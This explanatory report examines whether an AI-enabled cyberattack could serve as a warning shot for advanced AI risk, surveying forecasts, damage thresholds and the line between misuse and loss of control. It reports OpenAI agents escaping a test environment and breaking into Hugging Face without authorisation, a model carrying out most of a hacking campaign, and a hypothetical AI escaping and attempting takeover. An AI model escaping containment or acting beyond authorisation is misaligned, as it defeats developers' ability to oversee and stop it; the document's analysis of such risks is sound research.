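# AI-enabled cyber incidents as early warnings of advanced AI risk

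## What is a warning shot, and what is an AI-enabled cyber incident?

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect the first widely recognised AI catastrophe to be a damaging cyberattack in which AI does much of the work. Some also hope that such an attack will prompt governments to act against the larger danger of people losing control of AI systems far more capable than today's. An AI-enabled cyber incident is any unauthorised access to computer systems, or disruption of them, in which AI did a material part of the work.

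Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers are privately rehearsing for the backlash after a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the event will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They see no chance of regulation before it happens, and they want to shape the laws that American leaders would turn to afterwards. OpenAI told Curi that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

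The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and practised forecasters in May and June 2026. The sources they most often named for a major AI harm event were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means services a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, banking, health care and communications. Some respondents expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could cause a global catastrophe. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, rejected a cruder form of this hope, which is that smaller AI disasters will come before a really big one and that people who see them will "easily do what we suggest".

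The expectation and the hope together contain four claims:

1. The event happens.
2. It comes before other AI disasters.
3. People recognise AI's part in it.
4. The response reduces the larger risk.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. If someone gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones came true, the chance that all four come true is only about 24%.

People have long doubted the first claim. Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that Americans debating cybersecurity have repeated the same story for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable and Washington will act only after it happens. In a 1996 study, RAND, an American research institute, imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Thirty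 years of false alarms do not refute a forecast about attackers with much better tools, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence beyond the fact that serious people are worried.

The second claim could fail if a near miss turned into a disaster. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* cites a report that American troops almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's inaccurate output. If they had boarded it, the first widely recognised AI disaster might have been a military one.

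Recognition, the third claim, can go wrong because people may miss AI's part in an attack or see AI where there was none. Within one week in late 2026, computer systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article, describes how the failures added to a sense that AI was causing chaos, although it treats such outages as self-inflicted.

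As for the fourth claim, a government could respond to a cyberattack entirely by hardening, which means making systems harder to attack or quicker to recover. That might be worth the money, but it would not affect the development of more capable AI.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is an event that does limited harm, or nearly does harm, and leads decision-makers to take a larger danger seriously. Writers on AI often draw on examples from nuclear power, such as the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which stopped well short of a catastrophe. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI warning shots* recounts how the public nevertheless became much more worried about nuclear safety and successfully demanded more regulation.

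The parallel with Three Mile Island is weaker for a cyberattack than for some other AI accidents. After the reactor there failed, the public asked for stricter rules on reactors. After an AI-enabled cyberattack, the public could ask for stricter rules on AI or for better security on the hacked computers, and the second demand is more familiar.

*What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gave an early definition of "warning shot" in writing on AI risk. It is an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had already coined the related term "fire alarm" in 2017. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a fire alarm signals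 that AGI, AI with roughly human-level general ability, may be close. It need not involve any damage or misbehaviour.

Kokotajlo's threshold for a warning shot was that it change the minds of more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time. One reader replied that COVID-19 would probably fail such a test for pandemic risk, and Kokotajlo agreed that events which convince perhaps 10% of sceptics also deserve attention. Another reader wanted the test to be whether half of AI capabilities researchers stop work for six months or more. This reader pointed out that people can change their minds and then race to build advanced AI first because they think they know how to fix the problem.

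Kokotajlo's own example was an AI system that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets no further than North Korea. He thought such events unlikely because an AI too weak to do frightening damage would produce no warning, one strong enough would succeed, and one in the narrow range between would probably wait. The reader who had raised COVID-19 disagreed and expected many smaller failures that look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users. Both were discussing AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them. An attack by a criminal gang using an AI hacking tool is a different kind of event, and anyone who calls it a warning shot for loss of control has to show the connection.

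Others define warning shots by their size. *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by raising concern about later ones. It calls any event that raises concern, even a persuasive book, a "warning sign". Very few cyberattacks could qualify as warning shots under that definition. But according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the phrase in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents had exploited security flaws without causing a global catastrophe.

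Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, rejects the concept of a warning shot on the grounds that it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can alarm one person and seem to another like a minor bug that engineers can easily fix. The objection is partly right. If the definition includes the effect on decision-makers, nobody can identify a warning shot on the day it happens, and it is true by definition that warning shots make people take AI risk seriously. A more useful claim to test is that a particular kind of incident will have that effect, which depends on factors such as how sudden the harm is and whether people blame AI for it.

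### Incidents, damaging events and catastrophes

Most cyber incidents are small, so it helps to set size thresholds. The ones below come from existing questions and surveys, and their exact values are arbitrary.

- An incident has a threshold of zero. A single intrusion counts even if nobody dies and the victim loses no money.
- A damaging event kills at least 100 people or costs at least $1 billion. These figures come from Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on a forecasting site, which measures the cost in 2021 dollars.
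- A catastrophe kills more than 1 million people or costs more than $100 billion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of expert judgement, gives these as examples of catastrophic harm, and also counts intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

A cyberattack can cost billions without killing anyone, so financial loss will often determine whether it counts as a damaging event. In 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what Antena 3 calls the largest heist in history. That sum is well over the threshold. To count as an AI event, a theft also needs AI attribution, the judgement that AI materially contributed to the incident. Investigators can know who carried out an attack without knowing whether AI materially contributed to it.

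Forecasters and companies set these thresholds at very different levels. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a "major AI-driven harm event" with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. It defined a "global catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. A second Metaculus question used a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. An attack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe by the MIT figures and a major harm event by the Forecasting Research Institute's, but it would not meet the second Metaculus question's threshold.

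They also differ on which causes count. Both Metaculus questions cover only AI malfunction, so an attack by criminals whose AI worked as intended would not count, however large it was. A question on the prediction market Manifold about 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, included misuse and use in conflict. Forecasters at Samotsvety (2024), a group that publishes estimates of large risks, were unsure whether to count a war caused by AI as an AI risk at all.

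Some definitions set no numerical threshold. The executives in Curi's account describe lost services. For *The Big One* (2026), Axios asked former officials and security experts to picture a major AI-enabled attack, and the article's examples are hospitals shut down, cities blacked out and core government systems disrupted. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* uses a political test: the attack must be severe enough to force an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations. No attack has met this test so far. Because the test counts only attacks that provoke a reaction, it cannot be used to find out whether large attacks provoke reactions.

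So two people who predict "the first AI catastrophe" can be predicting different events. The probability of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from any AI cause is little help in estimating how likely a blackout is, and even less help in estimating how likely a rogue AI is.

### Degrees of AI involvement

Accounts of cyber incidents rely on a few technical terms.

- A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker could use to get in or do damage.
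- An exploit is a piece of code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability.
- A patch is a software update that fixes a vulnerability.
- Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or systems so that the attacker can demand payment.
- A test environment is a set of computers, meant to be closed off from real systems, where developers try out software or an AI model.

AI can be involved in an attack to different degrees. At the lowest level, it advises a human attacker. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly stole the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for help finding places to sell it. The same hacker allegedly used other AI tools for the theft itself, so the level of involvement can vary within a single campaign.

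In incidents with more AI involvement, AI does most of the work while people direct it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which it estimated that its own model had done 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that people had stepped in "only sporadically", as quoted in TechRadar's *If hackers can use AI to automate massive cyber attacks*.

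AI can also act without authorisation, as when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Misuse is harm caused by people who direct an AI system to do it, whether the system advises an attacker or works under the attacker's direction. The Hugging Face breach is a case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator authorised and they fail to prevent or stop it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts divide the paths to a much larger catastrophe in the same way, between people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. A criminal who uses a model to steal also makes it do something its developer forbade, but this is misuse because a person chose the harm. If an attacker's AI agent went beyond the attacker's instructions, the incident would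 involve both misuse and loss of control.

How much of the work AI does in an incident is a poor guide to what kind of danger the incident reveals. An agent can run nearly a whole attack by itself and do exactly what its operator wanted. People can learn from such an attack who can obtain capable models, how well the developers' safeguards hold, and how poorly defended the victims were. They could prevent the next one by catching the criminals, restricting access to the model or patching the target. Restricting access works badly for open-weight models because their parameters are public, and anyone can run them without the developer's safeguards.

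When an AI system breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, its developer has failed to predict and contain it. Developers' ability to do both matters more as systems become more capable, so a small unauthorised break-in can be stronger evidence about loss of control than a much costlier robbery by a criminal using AI.

Enikos' *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek news article, relays a Washington Post comparison of the two kinds of incident. In one case, people sent more than 30 AI agents to rob a company, and the agents overwhelmed its defences in 14 minutes, stole its data and locked its files for ransom. In the other, the Hugging Face breach, researchers had told their models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and the models then behaved in ways nobody had foreseen or authorised. The newspaper concluded that the machines in both cases pursued goals that people had set, and that fear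 of machines with goals of their own distracts from people who use AI against one another. It may well be right about the goals, but loss of control does not require a machine with its own goals, because an agent that pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means already meets the definition.

Many security specialists share the newspaper's priorities. Antena 3 reports that Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, is among those who told the Financial Times that talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from AI-assisted crime and cyberwarfare. The publication Big Technology also considers a disaster caused by people using AI more likely than one caused by a rogue system. If they are right, the first recognised AI catastrophe will probably be a case of misuse, and governments would have to draw conclusions about loss of control from an event that did not demonstrate it.

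## What do forecasts say about a first AI catastrophe?

Forecasters have estimated the chance of a major AI disaster and of several kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack. Their questions differ in deadlines, thresholds and causes, so the answers are hard to compare.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most relevant survey is the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from May and June 2026. The Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but it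 is weak evidence of skill over the 24 years that some LEAP questions cover.

The Institute asked how likely a major AI-driven harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) was before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

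Multiplying the experts' answers gives rough probabilities of about 16% by 2031 (62% × 25%) and 31% by 2035 (62% × 50%).

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | about 18% | 35% | 70% |

Only the last column contains answers that people gave. The others are rough because they multiply two medians, and the result may differ from the median of the forecasters' combined estimates. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 5%, 60% and 25% chance of it happening by 2031. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to about 16%. But multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 1%, 37% and 23%, so the median is 23%. If the timing answers were 60%, 5% and 25% instead, the two medians would be the same, but the median combined estimate would be 12%.

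The multiplication also assumes that forecasters were estimating when the event would happen, given that it happens before the end of 2050. If some of them were estimating when it would happen given that it happens at any time, the right multiplier is the chance that it ever happens, and the results in the table are too low. Experts on the panel also disagree a lot, and many may hold views far from 16%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

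Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and AI-introduced infrastructure errors as the cause, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking doesn't show how likely a cyberattack is to come first, because a cause can top the list with well under half of the mentions, and cyberattacks share the top with infrastructure errors, which involve no attacker. The categories also overlap. For example, a gang that uses AI to shut down a hospital has both carried out a cyberattack and used AI as a weapon. Even if cyberattacks made up half of the total risk, which is a generous guess, the chance of one this large by 2031 would be about 8%.

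LEAP's cybercrime forecasts help show how large the $100 billion threshold for a single event is. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. With rapid progress, experts saw a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, so even in that pessimistic case, a year of reported cybercrime could fall short of the threshold. Respondents also expected much of the growth to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, which takes money from many victims over time. The comparison is imperfect because FBI totals leave out unreported crime and most of the wider economic damage from something like a blackout. An attack could also qualify by killing 50 people, whatever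 it cost.

The experts considered a global catastrophe, defined as one killing more than 10% of people, far less likely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), they gave an AI-related one a 0.3% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 5% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

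The experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event and a 2% chance of a global catastrophe, so they think that even if a major AI disaster happens, a global one by 2050 is unlikely. This is equally consistent with the hope that smaller disasters will lead people to prevent larger ones and with the view that killing 800 million people is very difficult, whether or not anyone learns from earlier disasters.

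The Institute also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Respondents who expected early restrictions cited enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected later restrictions argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

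These answers fit poorly with the idea that governments will act only after a disaster. If there is a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030 and a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, the chance of a restriction with no major harm event before it is at least 34%. Smaller incidents could still prompt the restriction, and blocking one release is a much smaller step than regulating the industry. But the AI executives who told Curi they saw no chance of regulation before a catastrophe appear more pessimistic than the panel.

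### The MIT Delphi study

A higher figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026), the MIT-led study whose definition of a catastrophe appeared in the previous section. Experts in the study gave "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" an average 21% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, with a confidence interval of about 15% to 28%. This estimate assumes that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. If they instead make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts, it falls to 12%.

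In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

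The 21% figure is hard to use here because its category combines cyberattacks, including malware, with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An expert worried about engineered pandemics and an expert worried about blackouts could both have answered 21%, and there is no way to tell their answers apart. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category ranges from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. They kept it this broad because experts already had to rate 24 risks under two scenarios, and splitting the risks further would have made the survey too long.

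The category is also limited to harm by people who deliberately use AI as a tool. Cyberattacks that could come from misuse, accident or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals belong under "dangerous capabilities", which experts gave 21.5%. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would fit better there. But that category also includes persuasion, weapons design and other abilities, and it overlaps with the first, so the two figures can't simply be added.

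Press coverage made the result sound deadlier than it was. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". But the 21% estimate also covers outcomes such as $150 billion in damage with no deaths, or the collapse of democratic norms.

The experts may not all have been thinking of a single event. They rated harm over five years, and Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion partly because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. If the experts were counting cumulative harm, several years of AI-enabled attacks could add up to a catastrophe without any one of them shocking the public, which would make them a poor warning shot.

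The MIT figure is hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave one category of risk a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts implied a chance of only about 16% by 2031, even though their event could have any AI cause and required only 50 deaths. The MIT figure may be higher partly because Saeri and colleagues added up losses and counted intangible harm. Averaging could also have raised it, since a few very high answers can pull up a mean without changing the median.

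The choice of experts probably also matters. Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants were specialists in AI risk without proven forecasting records, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. On LEAP's major harm question, however, the superforecasters gave the higher estimate.

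When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list of risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks. No other risk was picked more often.

### Forecasts that have come due

Three questions about AI-enabled cyberattacks have passed their deadlines, and none of the events happened. The most detailed is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which opened in December 2025 and covered the period before 1 July 2026. A "yes" required all of the following:

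1. The attackers made substantial use of AI. AI-written phishing messages could be enough, and so could credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled".
2. A government, a major security company or a similar body attributed the attack to a state or a state-linked group.
3. The attack measurably disrupted critical infrastructure in one of the 19 individual countries in the G20. Examples included a service outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million.

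The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%. The question required little damage and little AI involvement, but its attribution requirement excluded many attacks. If a criminal gang with no ties to a state had used AI to black out a city, the attack would not have counted. Spying that disrupted nothing did not count either, which ruled out campaigns like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The result means that nobody credibly reported an attack that met all three conditions. AI may still have contributed to disruption by criminals or unidentified attackers.

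The other two questions ran on Metaculus and covered the period to the end of 2024. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack. The final forecast, from 84 forecasters, was 0.5%. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc.* (Metaculus, 2023) asked whether a major attack would use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "in some important way". The final forecast, from 132 forecasters, was 0.4%. This second question did not require a billion-dollar loss or damage to infrastructure, though "major" and "important" are open to interpretation.

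This record is reassuring about the past but almost useless for judging forecasters. The percentages are final values, and it is easy to be right just before a deadline. If the three events were independent, the final forecasts implied a 95% chance that none would happen. Forecasts of 16% for each event would still have implied a 59% chance of that outcome. The Metaculus questions also closed long before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

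### Open questions and Altman's warning

Forecasts on some open questions are much higher than LEAP's. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or cost $200 billion before 2032. Any such event would also pass LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so the Metaculus forecast implies at least a 40% chance of LEAP's event by the same date. That is more than double what the expert medians imply for 2031. Only 41 people had answered the Metaculus question, which is a reason to trust the forecast less.

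When 135 people had answered the Metaculus question about the smaller malfunction described in the previous section, with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, their median forecast was 75% and their mean was 64%. The mean is lower than the median, so a minority of forecasters must have thought the malfunction much less likely than 75%.

In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack targeting AI systems would cause a significant US power blackout before 2028. The question, which is still open, has limited relevance to AI-enabled attacks because it requires AI to be the target. An attack on an AI system that helps run the grid could count even if the hacker used no AI, but an AI agent's attack on ordinary grid computers would not.

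AI models now provide more frequent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several leading models estimate catastrophic risks, including cyber risk, every week. There is some evidence that AI can forecast well. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. But as with human superforecasters, success on questions that resolve within a season is limited evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters years away.

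The best-known prediction of a catastrophic cyberattack came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said only that one was possible. In April 2026, Axios (2026) asked him about the fear among senior officials and executives that new AI models could enable what Axios called a "world-shaking cyberattack" that year. Altman replied, "I think that's totally possible", and added that he suspected the next year would bring "significant threats we have to mitigate from cyber".

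Altman's word "possible" could mean a probability of 2% or 40%, so no outcome could show that he was wrong. He was more confident that there would be serious threats that people would have to counter, but that prediction was much easier to fulfil. OpenAI's own agents provided an example three months later by breaking into Hugging Face. Axios noted that Altman has every reason to hype the technology because it helps OpenAI raise money. In September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", but again gave no probability or way to test the claim. He knows more about unreleased models than most forecasters do, so his concern deserves some weight, but nobody can compare it directly with LEAP's 16%.

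### What no forecast has asked directly

None of these forecasters was asked which kind of AI disaster will come first. A direct question would need a threshold, a list of causes that do not overlap, and a distinction between misuse and loss of control. Forecasters would then predict which cause will produce the first event to cross the threshold. LEAP's list of causes comes closest, but it does not include a probability for each cause.

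The questions also combine whether an attack happens with whether people recognize AI's role in it. RAND required credible reports that AI was involved, and dschwarz and will_aldred required an AI cyberattack to be widely blamed. In both cases, a "no" could mean that no attack happened or that one did and people missed AI's role. Asking first about the damage and then about AI attribution would separate these two possibilities.

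LEAP's forecast of government restrictions does not depend on whether a disaster has happened. A conditional question is missing, such as how likely the United States is to pass a law limiting the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, within two years if an AI-enabled cyberattack costs more than $1 billion in 2027. The same forecasters would also need to estimate how likely the law is without the attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post on the limits of AI forecasting, explains that prediction markets seldom run conditional questions because they attract fewer customers than sports betting and are awkward to administer, since traders need refunds when the condition fails. AI models could answer these questions cheaply, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year before the post, they did significantly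 worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Even good conditional forecasts could mislead. Astral Codex Ten points out that people who ask what will happen if an event occurs usually want to know what the event would cause. But a billion-dollar AI-enabled attack is more likely when AI is improving quickly, and governments may then regulate AI even without an attack. Forecasters could therefore give an AI law a 40% chance with the attack and 15% without it, even if the attack itself would change few votes. Asking for both forecasts at a fixed speed of AI progress, as LEAP already does for global catastrophes, would remove some of that distortion.

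## Why might a cyberattack come before other AI harms?

The case for expecting a cyberattack first has five premises:

1. AI becomes good at hacking earlier than it becomes good at other dangerous work.
2. An attack needs no laboratory or physical material.
3. Many people would be willing to carry one out.
4. Many targets are poorly defended.
5. The damage can be large enough for people to call it a disaster.

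The first four factors make AI-enabled attacks likely. The fifth, which is the hardest to establish, determines whether one of those attacks becomes the first AI disaster.

### Early skill at hacking

Hacking happens on computers, and much of it is programming, a skill that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve in their models. Success is also easy to check, because an exploit either works or doesn't. This makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward successful attempts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about 50 experts, who credited this kind of training with making AI systems better at planning and carrying out multi-step tasks. The best models already matched or beat human experts on many narrow, well-defined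 tasks, particularly in programming. Several participants warned that high test scores don't necessarily lead to real-world effects.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) report on a survey of security experts and superforecasters that they ran between July 2025 and January 2026. At that time, the best models were good at finding vulnerabilities but weak at writing exploits for them. The median expert expected AI to help moderately skilled hackers produce the most powerful kind of exploit by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

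*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI's hacking skill could translate into harm. For each of nine kinds of attack, it estimates how many people would attempt it, how often they would try, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. It then estimates how those numbers would change if attackers had AI that reached a given score on two hacking tests. In seven of the nine models, the best AI available at the time raised the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase, so AI seems to lead to both more attacks and more effective ones.

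These estimates are weak evidence because human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models. Language models role-playing as experts estimated it in the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

It is also unclear how much attackers need the extra skill. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought AI had so far improved existing attack methods without transforming them. Criminals still relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known flaws because those methods paid well, and one participant saw no reason for them to build new tools when the old ones worked. The roundtable took place before the most capable models of 2026, but a profitable gang still has little reason to change its methods. AI may make more difference to people who currently can't carry out a serious attack.

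### No laboratory required

Attackers can copy software at almost no cost and send it anywhere in seconds. Someone building a biological weapon has to obtain materials, handle them safely and repeat failed experiments, and a chatbot can only give advice for most of that work.

This advantage applies to theft, spying and the destruction of data, but much less to attacks meant to break machinery. One example is Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Halstead and Righetti collected estimates that the software cost $3 million to $20 million to develop. The whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion because it also required human spies and tests on replica centrifuges. An AI that wrote all the code for free would have saved at most a few percent of the budget.

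### Willing attackers

The best evidence that many people would launch destructive cyberattacks comes from the years when it was easy to do so. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms, which are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Thirteen of them appeared before 2005, and individual hackers probably released eight of those 13. One of the most widespread, ILOVEYOU, took one person about two weeks to create and infected roughly 50 million computers in 2000. Some of the worms' creators wanted money, but others apparently wanted to cause widespread destruction or show off their skill.

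Email filters and automatic updates later made worms much harder to spread. The list contains only two worms from after 2008, WannaCry and NotPetya, and governments were behind both. Halstead and Righetti conclude that less skilled hackers can no longer release major worms, and they see little reason to think that such people have stopped wanting to.

They and their survey respondents then estimated the chance that, in a given year, at least one attacker of each type would release a data-destroying worm if able to.

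| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The estimates in the first two rows are high partly because those rows cover so many people. Respondents put the number of hobbyists at about a million and lone professionals at 10,000 to 100,000, so at least a few would probably have even very rare motives. The groups disagreed most about organised teams. Halstead and Righetti gave a low estimate because they knew of no criminal gang that had knowingly released a worm to cause destruction on a national scale.

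Gangs have good reasons to avoid major worm attacks. The Ukrainian gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Worms are also a poor way to make money. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise funds, but the accounts connected with it received only about $250,000. North Korean hackers later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

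Governments also have to consider retaliation. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Axios that the United States would not necessarily confine its response to cyberspace. So the most capable attackers have reasons to hold back, and those most willing to cause indiscriminate damage are generally the least able to. This premise depends on AI making hobbyists and lone professionals more capable, or on a capable attacker doing more damage than intended, as happened with NotPetya. Russia aimed the attack at Ukraine, but much of the economic damage fell on other countries, including Russia.

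### Exposed targets and better-equipped defenders

Several of the former officials and security experts who spoke to Axios were most worried about water and electricity. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, also named communications, health care, logistics and travel. He expected a major attack to hit only one of these industries, because no attacker would waste its best tools on all of them at once. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that AI mostly makes existing weaknesses easier to exploit at scale.

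Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable expected defenders to close vulnerabilities too quickly for attackers to keep up. Attackers might then turn to deceiving people with convincing messages and fake voices, which AI also makes easier.

However, organisations are often slow to use the defences available to them. Participants said that security teams already receive more alerts than they can handle. They also said that compliance rules and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems delay AI defences, particularly in regulated industries.

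Halstead and Righetti think the balance between attackers and defenders will change over time. AI can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, but users still have to install the patches. According to data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to do so. People update faster now, and Halstead and Righetti guess that 90% of users of popular software install a patch within two weeks to three months. They expect a more capable model to raise the risk from worms during that period. The longer-term effect is uncertain, but defenders should start to benefit after six to twelve months, as developers replace old software with new versions that AI has checked for flaws.

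A temporary advantage for attackers would be enough to cause a first disaster, even if AI eventually made everyone safer. Developers also release new models every few months, so a new period of higher risk may begin before the last one ends.

### How much damage a worm can do

WannaCry and NotPetya spread in 2017 and may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, and NotPetya infected around 670,000, three-quarters of them in Ukraine.

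The NotPetya figure comes mainly from a study by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). They counted $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They then compared firms that did business with the victims to similar firms that did not, and estimated that the victims' customers lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The total, $9.1 billion, could be too high because rival companies may have picked up some of the lost sales. It could also be too low because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, the country with the most infections. A cruder method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the national loss, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

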